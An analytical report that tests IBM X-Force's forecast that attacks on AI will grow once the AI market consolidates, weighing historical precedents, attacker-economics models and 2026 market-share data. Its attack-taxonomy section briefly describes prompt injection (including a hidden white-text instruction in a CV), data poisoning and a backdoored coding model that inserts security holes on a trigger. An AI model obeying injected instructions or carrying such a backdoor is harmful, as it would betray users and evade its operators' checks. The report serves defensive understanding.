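# Attacks on AI models, training data and AI services as the AI market consolidates

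## The forecast, and what counts as an attack on AI

An attack on an AI system is an attempt to break into it, steal from it, or make it behave in ways its owner did not intend. Security researchers call the people behind such attempts threat actors, and these include criminal gangs and state agencies. They may target a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, or the servers, data, software and accounts the model depends on. A system's attack surface is all the points where someone could attack it.

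IBM's *X-Force Threat Intelligence Index*, published in February 2024, predicted that attackers would begin to target AI broadly once the market had settled on common ways of deploying it and on a small number of vendors. The trigger, which can be called the market-dominance threshold, comes when one technology nears a 50% share of the market, or when no more than three technologies are left competing in it. Criminals would then invest more in attacking AI, and easy-to-use toolkits and attacks at scale would follow. X-Force, the arm of IBM that investigates break-ins and tests clients' defences, reasoned that a criminal who builds a tool wants it to work on most organisations in the world, and that no AI product was that common in 2024. It based the threshold on the history of Windows Server, Microsoft 365 and rented cloud computing.

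*Securing generative AI*, which the IBM Institute for Business Value wrote for executives with the cloud company Amazon Web Services, made the same forecast later in 2024. It said that "a consolidated AI threat surface is only starting to form" ("threat surface" is IBM's phrase for attack surface) and that attackers would target AI systems more broadly once the industry had matured around common technologies and service models. It described this convergence as well underway. The X-Force analysts had sounded less sure a few months earlier, when they placed AI in a "pre-mass market period", with start-ups and large companies still competing to produce the design that buyers would settle on.

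Despite its figures, the forecast is imprecise. X-Force did not define "a technology", which for AI could mean a model, a vendor's service, a type of chip or a piece of connecting software, and one of these markets can consolidate while another stays fragmented. X-Force also gave no date. In the index, its analysts assessed that dominance "will trigger" the maturing of AI as an attack surface, but in the press release IBM (2024) wrote that it "could". The forecast is hard to refute, because a year with few attacks is consistent with it unless people agree that the market has consolidated. Attacks at scale in a market that is still fragmented would count clearly against it, as would a consolidated market that criminals leave alone. IBM also sells the kind of protection these publications recommend, which is a good reason to test the forecast on incidents that other organisations have investigated.

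### The parts of a deployed system

The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber-intelligence agency, lists the parts of an AI system in its guidance *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025) as training data, a model, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. An attacker who exploits a flaw in one of these could expose the training data, degrade the system or run malicious code on it, depending on the part. Agencies from seven other countries have since co-signed the guidance, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations for artificial intelligence*.

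Dividing AI systems into finer layers makes it easier to see which part each attack targets. Suppose an insurer gives its claims staff an AI assistant that answers questions about policies and drafts letters. The bottom layer is the chips, usually graphics processors in a data centre. They are expensive to buy or rent, so computing time alone is worth stealing. The server software that runs on them spreads the work over many machines, loads the model and answers requests. If the insurer leaves that software open to the internet without a password, a stranger can send it commands.

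The model's training data is mostly text collected from the web, and the insurer may add its own claims records in a shorter second round of training, called fine-tuning. Few companies train a model from scratch. Many download a finished one from a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where anyone can publish models and datasets. The downloaded file can also contain harmful code. The model itself is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts, so anyone who copies the weights has the model.

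More software sits between the model and the staff. A gateway routes the company's requests to several different models and holds the keys for all of them, so an attacker who breaks into it could steal every key at once. The requests travel through a model API, the interface that programs use to query a model and that the provider uses to bill for the answers. Each request carries a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves who is asking. The assistant sits on top of these layers and has connectors that let it read mail, search documents or change records. Many connectors follow a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Having more connectors makes an assistant more useful both to the staff and to anyone who manages to steer it.

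Much of this is ordinary computing, which intruders can attack by ordinary means. When it announced the forecast, IBM said that a company's existing infrastructure is a gateway to its AI models, and that attackers can use it without new tactics.

### Who has to secure what

How much of this stack a company must defend depends on how it obtained its AI. The IBM Institute for Business Value distinguishes three ways of obtaining it, and borrows the idea that provider and customer share responsibility for security from cloud computing.

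| Route | Example | What the provider secures | What the customer secures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made application | ChatGPT, Claude, or the AI features in Microsoft 365 | Training data, model, infrastructure | Staff accounts, and what staff type or upload |
| Platform | An application built on a cloud company's pre-trained model | Part of the infrastructure, plus some built-in controls | The application, any data used for fine-tuning, access to the model, connections to other services, monitoring |
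| Own build | A model trained from scratch on the company's own data | At most the rented computing | Everything else, including the software libraries underneath |

On the first route, the provider handles most of the security work, but staff may paste confidential material into AI tools that the security team has not vetted and does not know about. IBM cites a study in which 41% of employees had acquired, modified or created technology without their IT department's knowledge. The platform route gives the customer considerably more responsibility, because it must also guard against tampering with its fine-tuning data and manage risks from the model's behaviour in use. Only a few well-funded organisations take the third route, and they inherit the weaknesses of every software component they build on. In separate IBM research, just 32% of executives said that they continuously monitored their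 software suppliers.

These routes matter to the forecast because they affect where an attacker gains most from a single attack. When thousands of companies use the same ready-made application, a criminal who gets past the provider's defences can reach all of them at once, though each company must still protect its own passwords and keys. Companies that build their own models share much less, but they may rely on the same free software, and a single flaw in it could affect many of them.

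Customers were not well prepared for their share. In a survey of 200 US-based executives in the third quarter of 2023, the IBM Institute for Business Value found that only 24% of generative AI projects included any security component, although 82% of respondents called secure and trustworthy AI essential to their business. The sample was small and covered only firms already piloting or using generative AI. IBM was still citing the 24% figure in April 2025, well over a year after the survey.

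### The main kinds of attack

In prompt injection, an attacker supplies text that a language model treats as an instruction. This works because the model reads instructions and material in the same stream of text. The OECD's summary of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy that Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) compiled for the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes between direct and indirect prompt injection. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the chat. In the indirect form, the attacker plants it where the model will later read it. For example, a job applicant might write in white letters on a white page that the screening assistant should rank this CV first. In evasion, the attacker gives no instructions but alters an input until the model misjudges it, as when a spammer misspells words until the filter lets the message through.

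Other attacks happen before a model is put into use. In data poisoning, someone plants material in the training data to change how the model behaves. A seller might flood review sites with praise for one brand of kettle so that a model trained on those sites recommends it. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a certain trigger. For example, a coding model might normally write sound programs but leave a security hole when a particular company's name appears in its input. Attackers can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data or by tampering with the model directly. In either case, ordinary testing can easily miss the backdoor because testers do not know the trigger.

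Attackers can also copy a model's abilities or recover its training data by querying it. Copying its abilities is called model extraction. Security Intelligence, IBM's security publication, describes an attacker who collects pairs of inputs and outputs and trains a surrogate model on them until it mimics the original. A rival might do this to a translation service by sending it a million sentences. Training one model on another's outputs, known as distillation, is routine when the owner agrees, but without permission it is a form of extraction. Recovering training data is called inversion. For example, an outsider who can only query a hospital's model might question it until it completes a real patient's record.

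Security teams that have never worked with AI would recognize the last two attacks. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker compromises a component or supplier to reach everyone who uses it, for instance by adding malicious code to a free library that thousands of companies use to connect their programs to models. Theft of access is simpler. For example, a stranger finds an API key that a developer left in a public file and uses it to run requests at the developer's expense. Security researchers call it LLMjacking when the thief uses or resells paid access to a language model.

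In *Securing generative AI*, IBM plotted eight threats by difficulty and potential impact. It advised executives to deal first with supply-chain attacks and data theft, because attackers prefer the most damage for the least effort. The chart has no separate entry for stolen access, and the closest is data theft through misused credentials. That now looks like an omission, because IBM (2026) reported that infostealers, malicious programs that collect passwords from infected computers, had exposed more than 300,000 ChatGPT credentials in 2025. Exposure means that an attacker could have got in, but the figure is not evidence that any account was compromised.

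Readers can disagree about whether supply-chain attacks and stolen keys should count towards the forecast. A narrow reading of "attacks on AI", limited to attacks on what is peculiar to models, would exclude both and leave far fewer incidents. IBM's own usage favours a broad reading, since its advice on securing AI covers the data, the model, the usage and the infrastructure around the models (IBM, 2025). The forecast is also about criminals' return on investment, so there is no reason to exclude the cheapest methods. The broad reading makes the forecast easier to fulfil, so it helps to know in each case whether the attacker was targeting the AI or affected it only incidentally.

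### Attacks with AI, and AI as bait

News coverage often runs attacks on AI together with attacks that use AI, in which the criminal has the model and the victim may have no AI at all. In its research for the 2024 index, X-Force found that a model could produce a deceptive phishing email in five minutes, compared with an average of 16 hours for a human team. X-Force also described WormGPT and FraudGPT, chatbots that sellers advertised to criminals as free of the usual restrictions, though it had not paid to test what they could do. By 2026 IBM's main worry was speed. In the IBM announcement of that year's index, Mark Hughes, who heads its cybersecurity services, said, "Attackers aren't reinventing playbooks, they're speeding them up with AI". These findings all concern attacks that use AI, so they are not evidence for or against the forecast.

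The 2024 index does not clearly separate attacks that use AI from attacks on AI. It counted more than 800,000 posts about AI and GPT on criminal forums in 2023, as a sign of interest, and argued that AI-enabled attacks would not become widespread until companies had adopted AI more fully. It then went straight on to look for a threshold at which criminals would attack AI itself. But a criminal can write phishing emails with a chatbot whether or not the victims have adopted AI, so market share hardly matters for attacks that use AI, though it does matter for attacks on AI.

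Malware that uses an AI brand only to get victims to click is not an attack on AI, because it doesn't involve the AI company's systems. For example, a fake installer with a chatbot's name and logo may carry a password stealer. If the malware then steals a login for the real chatbot and somebody uses it, that use is theft of access, which counts as an attack on AI.

IBM reviewed its forecast a year later, in the 17 April 2025 press release for the new index. It stated that large-scale attacks on AI technologies "didn't materialize in 2024" and that the incentives to develop specialised toolkits would grow with adoption. In the *X-Force 2025 Threat Intelligence Index*, IBM (2025) restated the threshold and answered whether the market had reached it: "Not quite, but adoption is growing." In support, it cited the 72% of companies that had brought AI into at least one business function in 2024.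 That figure measures how widely companies had adopted AI, whereas the threshold concerns how few technologies they were choosing between. The same passage mentions an active campaign against a widely used open-source AI framework, with victims in education, cryptocurrency and biopharma. IBM evidently did not regard that campaign as large-scale, and it has not published a figure for what would qualify.

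## Three precedents and the economics of choosing a target

X-Force based its threshold on past cybercrime. Its analysts identified the technology behind each of the three kinds of attack that criminals had concentrated on over the previous three years: ransomware, business email compromise and cryptojacking. They then compared the dates when those technologies came to dominate their markets with the dates when the attacks took off. IBM published the comparison in the 2024 index, and the dates match less closely than the forecast suggests.

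### Windows Server and ransomware

Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. To lock a whole company's files, a gang has to get from the first infected computer to all the others. On most corporate networks it does this through Active Directory, the Microsoft software that records which accounts exist and what each can open. Microsoft released Active Directory in 2000 as part of Windows Server. A year later Microsoft held 49% of the market for server operating systems, and by 2006 Windows had overtaken Unix.

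Spies were the first to take advantage. Between 2009 and 2011, intruders in a campaign known as Night Dragon used Active Directory administrator accounts to attack at least 12 oil, gas and petrochemical companies, and other intruders broke into the security firm RSA. In 2011 the French researcher Benjamin Delpy released Mimikatz, a tool that made it much easier to steal passwords from Windows networks. By 2014 criminals were using it to move through company networks to the payment tills, and some of the same gangs later moved on to ransomware.

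The first of these spying campaigns came eight years after the 49% figure, and the criminal campaigns came after thirteen. X-Force counts instead from 2006, when Windows became the most widely used server system, which shortens the gaps to three and eight years. However, Microsoft already had nearly half the market in 2001, and X-Force lists no attacks on Active Directory before 2009. Its account also offers another explanation, since Mimikatz made attacks easier only three years before the criminal campaigns. Active Directory may have had to be common before anyone would bother attacking it, but Mimikatz explains the timing better than market share does.

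### Microsoft 365 and email fraud

In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier, often from a hijacked mail account, and asks for a payment. The FBI was already tracking it as an emerging threat in 2013. In 2016, only 8.5% of Fortune 500 companies used Microsoft's online office suite, then called Office 365. X-Force puts the suite's market share at 48% in 2019, when the FBI received about 23,000 complaints of business email compromise, with losses of more than $1.7 billion. Within a year the FBI warned of phishing kits that imitated cloud email services. These kits are the best evidence for X-Force's argument in this case, because they show that criminals built tools to fit the product that most victims used.

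The 48% is weaker evidence. According to the notes to the index, it comes from a split of Exchange mailboxes between the cloud and companies' own servers. Exchange is Microsoft's mail software, so the figure tracks customers moving from one Microsoft product to another and doesn't show Microsoft gaining on its rivals. The FBI's loss figures cover fraud against all businesses, whichever mail service they used.

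The timing doesn't fit either, because if nearing 50% had triggered a surge, the steepest growth should have come afterwards. X-Force itself lists phishing and ransomware attacks on Office 365 users in 2016, long before the product neared a 50% share. Losses then grew by 87.5% in 2017, 77.78% in 2018 and 41.67% in 2019, so growth was slowing as the share approached 48%. They reached $2.7 billion in 2022, growing about 17% a year after 2019, although the cloud's share of mailboxes had climbed to 76%. In dollars, losses rose by roughly $0.3 billion in 2017, $0.5 billion in each of the next two years, and an average of about $0.3 billion a year from 2020 to 2022.

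### Rented computing and crypto-mining

Cryptojacking means mining cryptocurrency on other people's computers, so that the victim pays for the hardware and electricity. X-Force linked cryptojacking to the market for rented servers. It said the number of providers had fallen from 14 to six between 2017 and 2018, with the top three controlling roughly 60% of the market. Over the same period, the security company Symantec reported an 8,500% increase in mining malware. Intruders also mined on Amazon cloud accounts belonging to Tesla and the *Los Angeles Times*.

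There was no lag here, so it is hard to tell which came first. One of the news reports that X-Force cites dates the 85-fold rise to the last quarter of 2017 and connects it to the spike in bitcoin's price. IBM acknowledges that coin prices reached unprecedented levels at the time and probably added to the incentive. It also notes that much of the mining ran on home network devices and personal computers, whose owners were not part of the cloud market.

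The consolidation figures also need care, because the 14 and the six count only the vendors in the Magic Quadrant, a chart in which the research firm Gartner compares the companies it considers most important, not everyone selling rented servers. Six is also twice the maximum of three in X-Force's threshold. Later events in the index's timeline support the forecast better than the 8,500% figure does, because after 2018 criminals wrote mining worms specifically for cloud servers, and eventually a miner for a single Amazon service.

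### Three cases and a missing comparison

Security Intelligence (2024) presented the three cases as evidence of how a 50% market share affects cyber threats. But X-Force picked the cases because attacks followed, so they cannot establish a threshold. To establish one, the analysts would also have needed to examine technologies that passed 50% without attracting criminals, and technologies that criminals attacked at a much lower share. Popular products and cybercrime both grew for most of the past two decades, so almost any popular product will appear to rise along with cybercrime.

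The same index describes a possible counterexample. In 2023 criminals exploited MOVEit and GoAnywhere, two programs that companies use to send large files, and the gang CL0P used a single flaw in MOVEit to expose information on millions of people. X-Force attributed these attacks to the sensitive data that the programs handled and to how poorly companies had protected them, but gave no market share for either program. The precedents could also support a different market-share threshold. SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Declines as InfoStealers and AI Threats Gain Ground* (2024) interpreted them as showing that attacks took off once a platform had dominance "or at least one-third of market share".

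Even if a 50% threshold existed, lags of zero to thirteen years would make it nearly useless for predicting when attacks on AI will begin. X-Force's underlying reasoning about return on investment is more promising and can be tested separately from the three cases.

### The attacker's calculation

Consider a criminal who wants to infect as many computers as possible and must choose between platforms A and B. The return from either one can be written as

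return = share × chance of success × value − cost

where share is the fraction of potential victims who use the platform, value is what the criminal would earn if every potential victim used it and every attack worked, and cost covers the tools and the time needed to learn them. The criminal prefers B when its return is higher than A's.

Suppose an attacker can place a malicious advertisement in front of a million computers, of which 80% run A and 20% run B. Security software stops 80% of attacks on A and none on B, and each infected computer earns her $1. Attacking A brings in $160,000 (a million × 0.8 × 0.2) and attacking B brings in $200,000 (a million × 0.2 × 1), so B is the better target even though it is only a quarter as common. Now suppose she already owns a tool for A but would have to spend $60,000 developing one for B. Her return from B drops to $140,000, so she stays with A. If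 someone then offers a ready-made kit for B at $1,000, that return rises to $199,000 and she switches, even though market shares haven't changed.

Computerwoche's *Mac malware goes from game to serious* reported on one such kit, the Weyland-Yutani Bot, which the security firm CSIS called the first for building Mac malware. It did not create a thriving trade. In 2012, Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack* still described a black market with plenty of malware for Windows and hardly any for Macs, so anyone who wanted to attack Macs had to build the tools first.

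X-Force asked a slightly different question, which was when AI would become worth attacking at all. Platform A is then whatever crime the attacker already commits, and attacking the AI product has to be more profitable. Suppose that a gang's current scheme earns $100,000, a tool for attacking an AI product would cost $50,000, and the attack would earn $1 million if everyone used the product. The gang would earn more by switching once the product's market share passed 15%. If the attack could earn only $300,000, the share would have to pass 50%. IBM's remark that attackers need no new tactics to reach AI models suggests that the tool may often cost little, which would lower the required share.

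### O'Donnell's model of Mac malware

Adam O'Donnell, then at the email-security company Cloudmark, made the best-known attempt to calculate a threshold. In 2008 criminals were almost ignoring Macs, and market share did not seem to explain why. Gruber (2008) pointed out that Macs had about 5% of the market but almost none of the malware, rather than the roughly 5% one might have expected. He thought a big part of the reason was that Mac users were less willing to tolerate unwanted software.

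O'Donnell (2008), in *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)*, offered an answer from game theory. He assumed that Windows users ran antivirus software which stopped 80% of new malware, that Mac users ran none, and that every infected computer was worth the same. He left out costs. If *m* is the Macs' share of all computers, attacks on the two platforms pay equally well when

0.2 × (1 − *m*) = *m*

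which gives *m* = 0.2/1.2, or about 17%. Below that share every profit-seeking criminal does better on Windows, so the model leads one to expect hardly any Mac malware, whereas a simple proportional rule would lead one to expect a little.

The answer depends heavily on the 80%. If defences stop a fraction *d* of attacks on the dominant platform and none on the other, the switch comes at (1 − *d*)/(2 − *d*):

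| Attacks stopped on the dominant platform | Share at which the undefended platform pays better |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 50% | 33.3% |
| 80% | 16.7% |
| 90% | 9.1% |
| 93% | 6.5% |
| 99.7% | 0.3% |

Computerwoche reported that O'Donnell gave a threshold of about 6% if defences stop 90% of attacks, but his formula gives 9.1%. The threshold is 50% only if defences make no difference and the two platforms are equally valuable and take equal effort to attack. If an infected Mac were worth twice as much as an infected Windows computer, the original 17% would fall to about 9%.

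*Musings* (Farrow, 2012) recounts that the Flashback malware infected around 700,000 Macs in April 2012. Macs then had a share of about 11%, and under the model they should have been safe for a while longer. O'Donnell explained that antivirus software had become better than he had assumed. In a *Forbes* article carried by MacSurfer, Andy Greenberg tested this explanation using a recent trial in which the worst antivirus program caught 93.1% of malware samples and the best caught 99.7%. With 93% in the formula, the threshold fell to 6.5%, a share that Apple had passed years earlier. With the best program's score, criminals should have switched when Macs were still a rarity. The correction therefore made the prediction too early instead of too late.

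Criminals also did not abandon Windows once Macs had become worthwhile targets. MacDailyNews' *As Apple's Mac market share surges, hackers take aim at OS X* (2015) quoted the analyst Rich Mogull as saying that all the Mac malware ever found amounted to much less than an hour's worth of Windows malware. The costs that O'Donnell left out probably explain much of this, and he admitted that malware authors would have to spend valuable time learning a new system. Mac malware did eventually become a problem. In 2021 Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, called its level unacceptable, according to Slashdot's *Craig Federighi Says the Mac Has An 'Unacceptable' Malware Problem*. He was defending Apple's tighter control of the iPhone at the time, so he had reason to portray the Mac as less safe.

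Macs may already have reached the 17% threshold in some countries, which a criminal could have targeted. Engadget (2011) cited counts of web visitors that put Macs' share at between 11.7% and 17.6% in the United States, Canada and a number of European countries. The security company F-Secure thought the debate relied too much on market share. It traced a burst of Mac malware to criminals who had manipulated Google's image search to lead people to infected pages, and it expected the boom to end when Google fixed the problem. In the formula, the manipulation and the fix would change the chance of success but not share or value.

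### When everyone runs the same software

Security researchers worried about dominant platforms well before O'Donnell, but their concern was how far an attack would spread once launched. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) compared the world's reliance on Windows to a farm that grows a single crop. Windows then made up 94% of the consumer operating-system software sold in the United States, so a worm, which is malware that copies itself from one computer to the next, was very likely to find Windows on the next machine too. Spare computers were no help if they all had the same flaw, so the only protection was to use different kinds of system.

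Geer and colleagues proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the computers in a government or a critical industry. The figure matches X-Force's, but they meant it as a limit on damage and did not derive it from any calculation about when criminals become interested. Half of an industry's computers could still fail together under their rule. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had campaigned against Microsoft's dominance, published the report, which is a reason to be wary of the report's remedies. The argument about spread does not depend on who paid for the report, and Geer told InternetNews, in *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, that a world running only Linux would be just as bad.

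One of his critics, Gartenberg, replied in the same article that popularity draws attackers to any system, and that Mac users regularly suffered from viruses in the early 1990s, when Apple's market share was in double digits. A more fundamental reply is that a shared platform can be easier to defend, because one company can hire good engineers, watch for attacks on all its customers and send everyone the same fix. Geer and colleagues nearly conceded this when they wrote that the situation was dire enough for some to want Microsoft at the head of a command structure, though they thought the economic price too high.

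Central defence depends on repairs reaching users. Microsoft had issued a patch for the flaw behind the Slammer worm six months before the worm struck, but many customers had not installed it. The company was releasing one patch every six days, and few users could keep up. With Flashback, Apple caused the delay by taking 48 days to pass on a repair that Oracle had already released for Java, which left every Mac with Java exposed during that time. Apple's first patch then closed the hole and removed the malware.

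The difference matters for AI because companies obtain it in different ways. When a provider runs a model on its own servers, it can repair a flaw for all its customers in an afternoon without any of them installing anything. When thousands of companies run the same free server software themselves, each must decide to install the repair, as with Slammer. Consolidation raises the market share that attackers consider in both cases, but only a provider that runs the model itself can lower their chance of success against all its customers at once. If the leading provider does that well, O'Donnell's model suggests that some attackers will move to its smaller and less careful rivals.

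### Why most possible attacks never happen

All these calculations assume that the attacker can reach victims cheaply. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, spent years studying what happens when that isn't true. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) tried to explain why most internet users come to no harm in a given year, even though most ignore security advice and experts keep finding ways to break into their accounts. They argued that an attack on large numbers of people has to be profitable on average. Someone who knows your dog's name might be able to guess your bank password, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the few accounts it opened would be worth.

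Herley added two more constraints in a talk summary on the US National Science Foundation (NSF) website. An attacker must either use a method that scales to huge numbers of people or be very good at finding the few worth attacking, because each failure reduces the return. Attackers also compete for the same victims, which gives some of them a reason to leave the most popular platform. The simple formula leaves out this effect because it covers only one criminal at a time.

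Low market share can protect people so well because attackers have to find their victims. Suppose that each attempt costs $1 and a success earns $100. If 2% of the people approached are suitable victims, the attacker makes an average profit of $1 per attempt. If only 1% are suitable, she breaks even, and at 0.2% she loses an average of 80 cents per attempt. A fall in share from 2% to 1% therefore halves her income but eliminates her profit. This is the best argument for X-Force's view that a fragmented AI market should discourage criminals.

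The protection disappears, though, if attackers can tell in advance who uses what. A criminal who can scan the internet for a particular program, or search public files for a particular type of key, needs to spend money only on real prospects. Very valuable victims are another exception. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* showed that an attacker who works on people one at a time needs their value to be visible and concentrated in a few of them, as wealth is (fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth). Ordinary users escape such an attacker because they aren't worth the effort, but a company with an expensive AI account or a large store of customer data might be worth attacking whatever software it uses.

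Criminals also tend to keep using what already works. Allodi and Massacci (2015) proposed a "work-averse" attacker who has limited resources for developing new attacks, and tested the idea on Symantec's records of real attacks. They argued that most known flaws go unattacked, and that criminals develop new exploits in response to software updates more than to the discovery of new flaws. A criminal whose old exploit still works on enough computers has little reason to write another. This would help to explain the long wait in the Active Directory case, and AI could likewise pass X-Force's threshold well before most criminals take much interest in it.

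Attackers can also reach many victims through supply-chain attacks, which don't require a dominant platform, as SecurityWeek noted in its coverage of the forecast. Andy Piazza, X-Force's head of threat intelligence, told the magazine that these were the most likely attacks on the models themselves. Twenty competing AI products might each have 5% of the market and look too small to be worth attacking, but if all twenty load the same free library, an attacker who compromises that library can reach all of their customers.

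## How concentrated the AI market is, layer by layer

AI chips pass IBM's 50% test on most measures of global shipments, but cloud computing does not. The usage figures that companies announce are not enough to determine whether AI models pass it.

### AI chips

Nvidia supplied 62.5% of the AI computing power that the major chipmakers shipped between April and June 2026, according to estimates in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google*. Google supplied 25.4%, Amazon 4.6%, AMD 4.1% and the Chinese company Huawei 3.2%. Nvidia's share has been at least 58% in every quarter since early 2025, so it had passed 50% by then. The chip market does not meet IBM's other test, that no more than three technologies are left, because at least five companies make these chips. However, the top three account for 92.5% of the computing power.

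The estimates come from the research group Epoch AI, which describes its method in *AI Chip Sales*. The group converts every chip into equivalents of the H100, the Nvidia chip that was most widely used in 2023 and 2024, based on how many calculations per second each chip can do in theory. A recent Google chip counts as about 2.3 H100s. Most of the estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and the group is most confident in its Nvidia estimate. If Nvidia's true figure were a third lower and the others were right, Nvidia would still have about 53% of the total.

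Nvidia's position looks weaker if one counts chips and ignores how powerful they are. In October the research firm DIGITIMES forecast in *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026) that Nvidia would ship 9.1 million of the 26 million high-end AI chips bound for cloud data centres in 2027, or 35.1%. The growth rates in the forecast imply a share of about 49% for 2026. In December the firm lowered the 2027 figure to 33.1% because US export controls had tightened and large customers such as Google were using more chips of their own design, according to UDN's *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追* (2026). By this count Nvidia is at the threshold now and will be well below it within a year.

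Under other definitions of the market, Nvidia's share ranges from about a third to nine tenths. The *New York Times* estimates that roughly nine in ten chips in big AI projects come from Nvidia. In China, Nvidia had 34% of the market in the first half of 2026 and Huawei had 28%, according to unnamed industry reports cited in Yeniçağ's *Çin pazarında yapay zekâ depremi* (2026). JPMorgan found that Nvidia's share in agreements for future computing with leading AI developers had fallen to 39%, from more than 80% in 2023–2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces A New Challenge*.

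JPMorgan's older figure covers contracts, not shipments, but it suggests that Nvidia already dominated AI chips in February 2024, when X-Force described AI as a pre-mass market. Either X-Force did not have chips in mind, or AI had met the forecast's condition before X-Force published it.

Attackers probably depend less on who makes the chips than on the software used to program them, which for Nvidia chips is CUDA. Someone who steals computing time, for example, cares little which company made the processor. AMD has its own version of this software and says the two are not directly interchangeable, which makes switching expensive. But one AI developer told JPMorgan that getting models to run on AMD chips now took three days, compared with six to 12 months a year earlier, because newer AI models did much of the engineering. If AI also makes it this easy for criminals to adapt their tools,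 a fragmented market will protect its users less than it used to.

### Cloud computing

The widely quoted estimate that Amazon, Microsoft and Google receive about 63% of cloud infrastructure spending comes from Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Annual Revenue Run Rate Topped Half a Trillion Dollars* (2026). Synergy, which sells market data, estimated that companies spent $129 billion in the first quarter of 2026, with 28% going to Amazon, 21% to Microsoft and 14% to Google. The total covers rented servers, platforms for building software, and private clouds that a provider hosts for one customer. In public cloud services, which many customers share, the three companies have 67% of the market.

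Reporters sometimes mix up the two figures. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026) gave the three companies a combined 67% for the second quarter, but the individual shares it listed add up to 63%. Those shares fell to 26%, 19% and 16% in the third quarter, or 61% together, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026).

The combined share has barely changed in recent years, rising from 61% in the third quarter of 2023 to 63% two years later, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). However, the firm's *AI Helps to Stabilize Quarterly Cloud Market Growth Rate* originally put the 2023 figure at 66%. Synergy has since changed how it treats Microsoft, according to a footnote in its *Cloud Market Growth Surge Continues in Q3*, and this probably explains at least part of the five-point difference, which is larger than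 the two-point rise.

No cloud company is close to a 50% share, and many more than three companies remain. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, lists Oracle and Alibaba with 4% each, SpaceX with 3%, and Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce with 2% each. But when X-Force used the cloud as a precedent, it applied a looser standard and treated the 2018 market as consolidated with the top three companies at roughly 60%. By that standard, the cloud market had consolidated years before the forecast, and it is about as concentrated now as it was in 2018.

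These figures also cover the whole cloud market, and AI-specific services make up only about a third of it. Synergy says "neoclouds", newer companies that mostly rent out AI chips, have 5% of the total market but a substantially larger share of the AI part. The three leaders may therefore be less dominant in AI than in cloud computing generally. But Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

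### Models, hubs and free software

In the third quarter of 2026, Google's model APIs were processing almost 32 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute, over four times as many as a year earlier, and its Gemini chatbot had reached 1 billion users, according to Google's figures in IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026). Google is a serious rival to OpenAI and Anthropic, but these figures don't measure market share, because one person can use several chatbots and a provider with low prices may process a lot of text for little revenue.

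The choice of measure matters especially for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. JPMorgan found that Chinese open-weight models account for a large share of all tokens consumed. Their share of revenue would be much smaller, because companies can run them without paying the developer.

Among model hubs, Hugging Face probably passes the 50% test. When Nvidia announced that it was buying Hugging Face, it said that more than 18 million people use the hub to share more than 3 million models, and that more than 200,000 companies use it too. Nvidia gave no numbers for competing hubs.

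Concentration is harder to measure in free software for training models, running them and routing requests. This software has no sales to compare, and download counts include repeated automatic installs of the same program. A widely used free library can also serve customers of every chipmaker and cloud company. Amazon, for instance, says that PyTorch, a common toolkit for building and training models, runs on its chips without modification.

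| Market | Period | Finding | One technology near 50%? | Three or fewer left? | Source and its interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips, by computing power | April–June 2026 | Nvidia 62.5%, top three 92.5% | Yes, since early 2025 or before | No | Epoch AI, in Hindustan Times |
| AI chips, by number | 2026 | Nvidia about 49% | Yes, but falling | No | Calculated from DIGITIMES, which sells research |
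| AI chips in China | First half of 2026 | Nvidia 34%, Huawei 28% | No | No | Yeniçağ, from unnamed reports |
| Cloud infrastructure | July–September 2026 | Amazon 26%, top three 61% | No | No | Synergy, which sells market data, in TelecomTV |
| Model APIs | July–September 2026 | Google: almost 32 billion tokens a minute | Unclear | No | Google on its own product, in IT Masters Mag |
| Chatbots | July–September 2026 | Gemini: 1 billion users | Unclear | No | Google on its own product, in IT Masters Mag |
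| Model hubs | September 2026 | Hugging Face: over 3 million models | Probably | Unclear | Nvidia, the buyer |

### What market share misses

Two companies can use different AI providers and still be open to the same attack. Many of OpenAI's competitors, and much of the free software for running models, accept requests in the format that OpenAI designed for its own API. A customer can therefore switch models by changing little more than the web address and the key, and a criminal's tool for using stolen access needs few changes to work with another provider. In the formula for choosing a target, this lowers the cost of attacking smaller platforms, so their low market share protects them less.

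MCP has a similar effect on the connectors between assistants and other software. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, and OpenAI and Google later adopted it. Before there was a common standard, developers had to write a separate connector for each assistant. Now a single connector, including a malicious one, can work with several assistants.

Models that look independent may also be related. The IBM Institute for Business Value named Meta's Llama among the most popular open models that companies build on. Many models on Hugging Face are fine-tuned or compressed versions of others, so 3 million files represent far fewer separate designs. If someone planted a backdoor in a popular original, it might survive in the models derived from it, and people using those models might not know their origin.

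Even models with no common ancestor can share weaknesses. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues altered photographs so slightly that people could not see the difference, but an image-recognition network misidentified them. Networks that the researchers had built differently or trained on other data also misidentified many of the altered photographs. An attacker can therefore develop an input on a model she controls and try it on one she can only query. Image classifiers are much simpler than today's assistants, which may have filters around them, so we cannot infer from the experiment how often a malicious prompt that works on one assistant would work on another.

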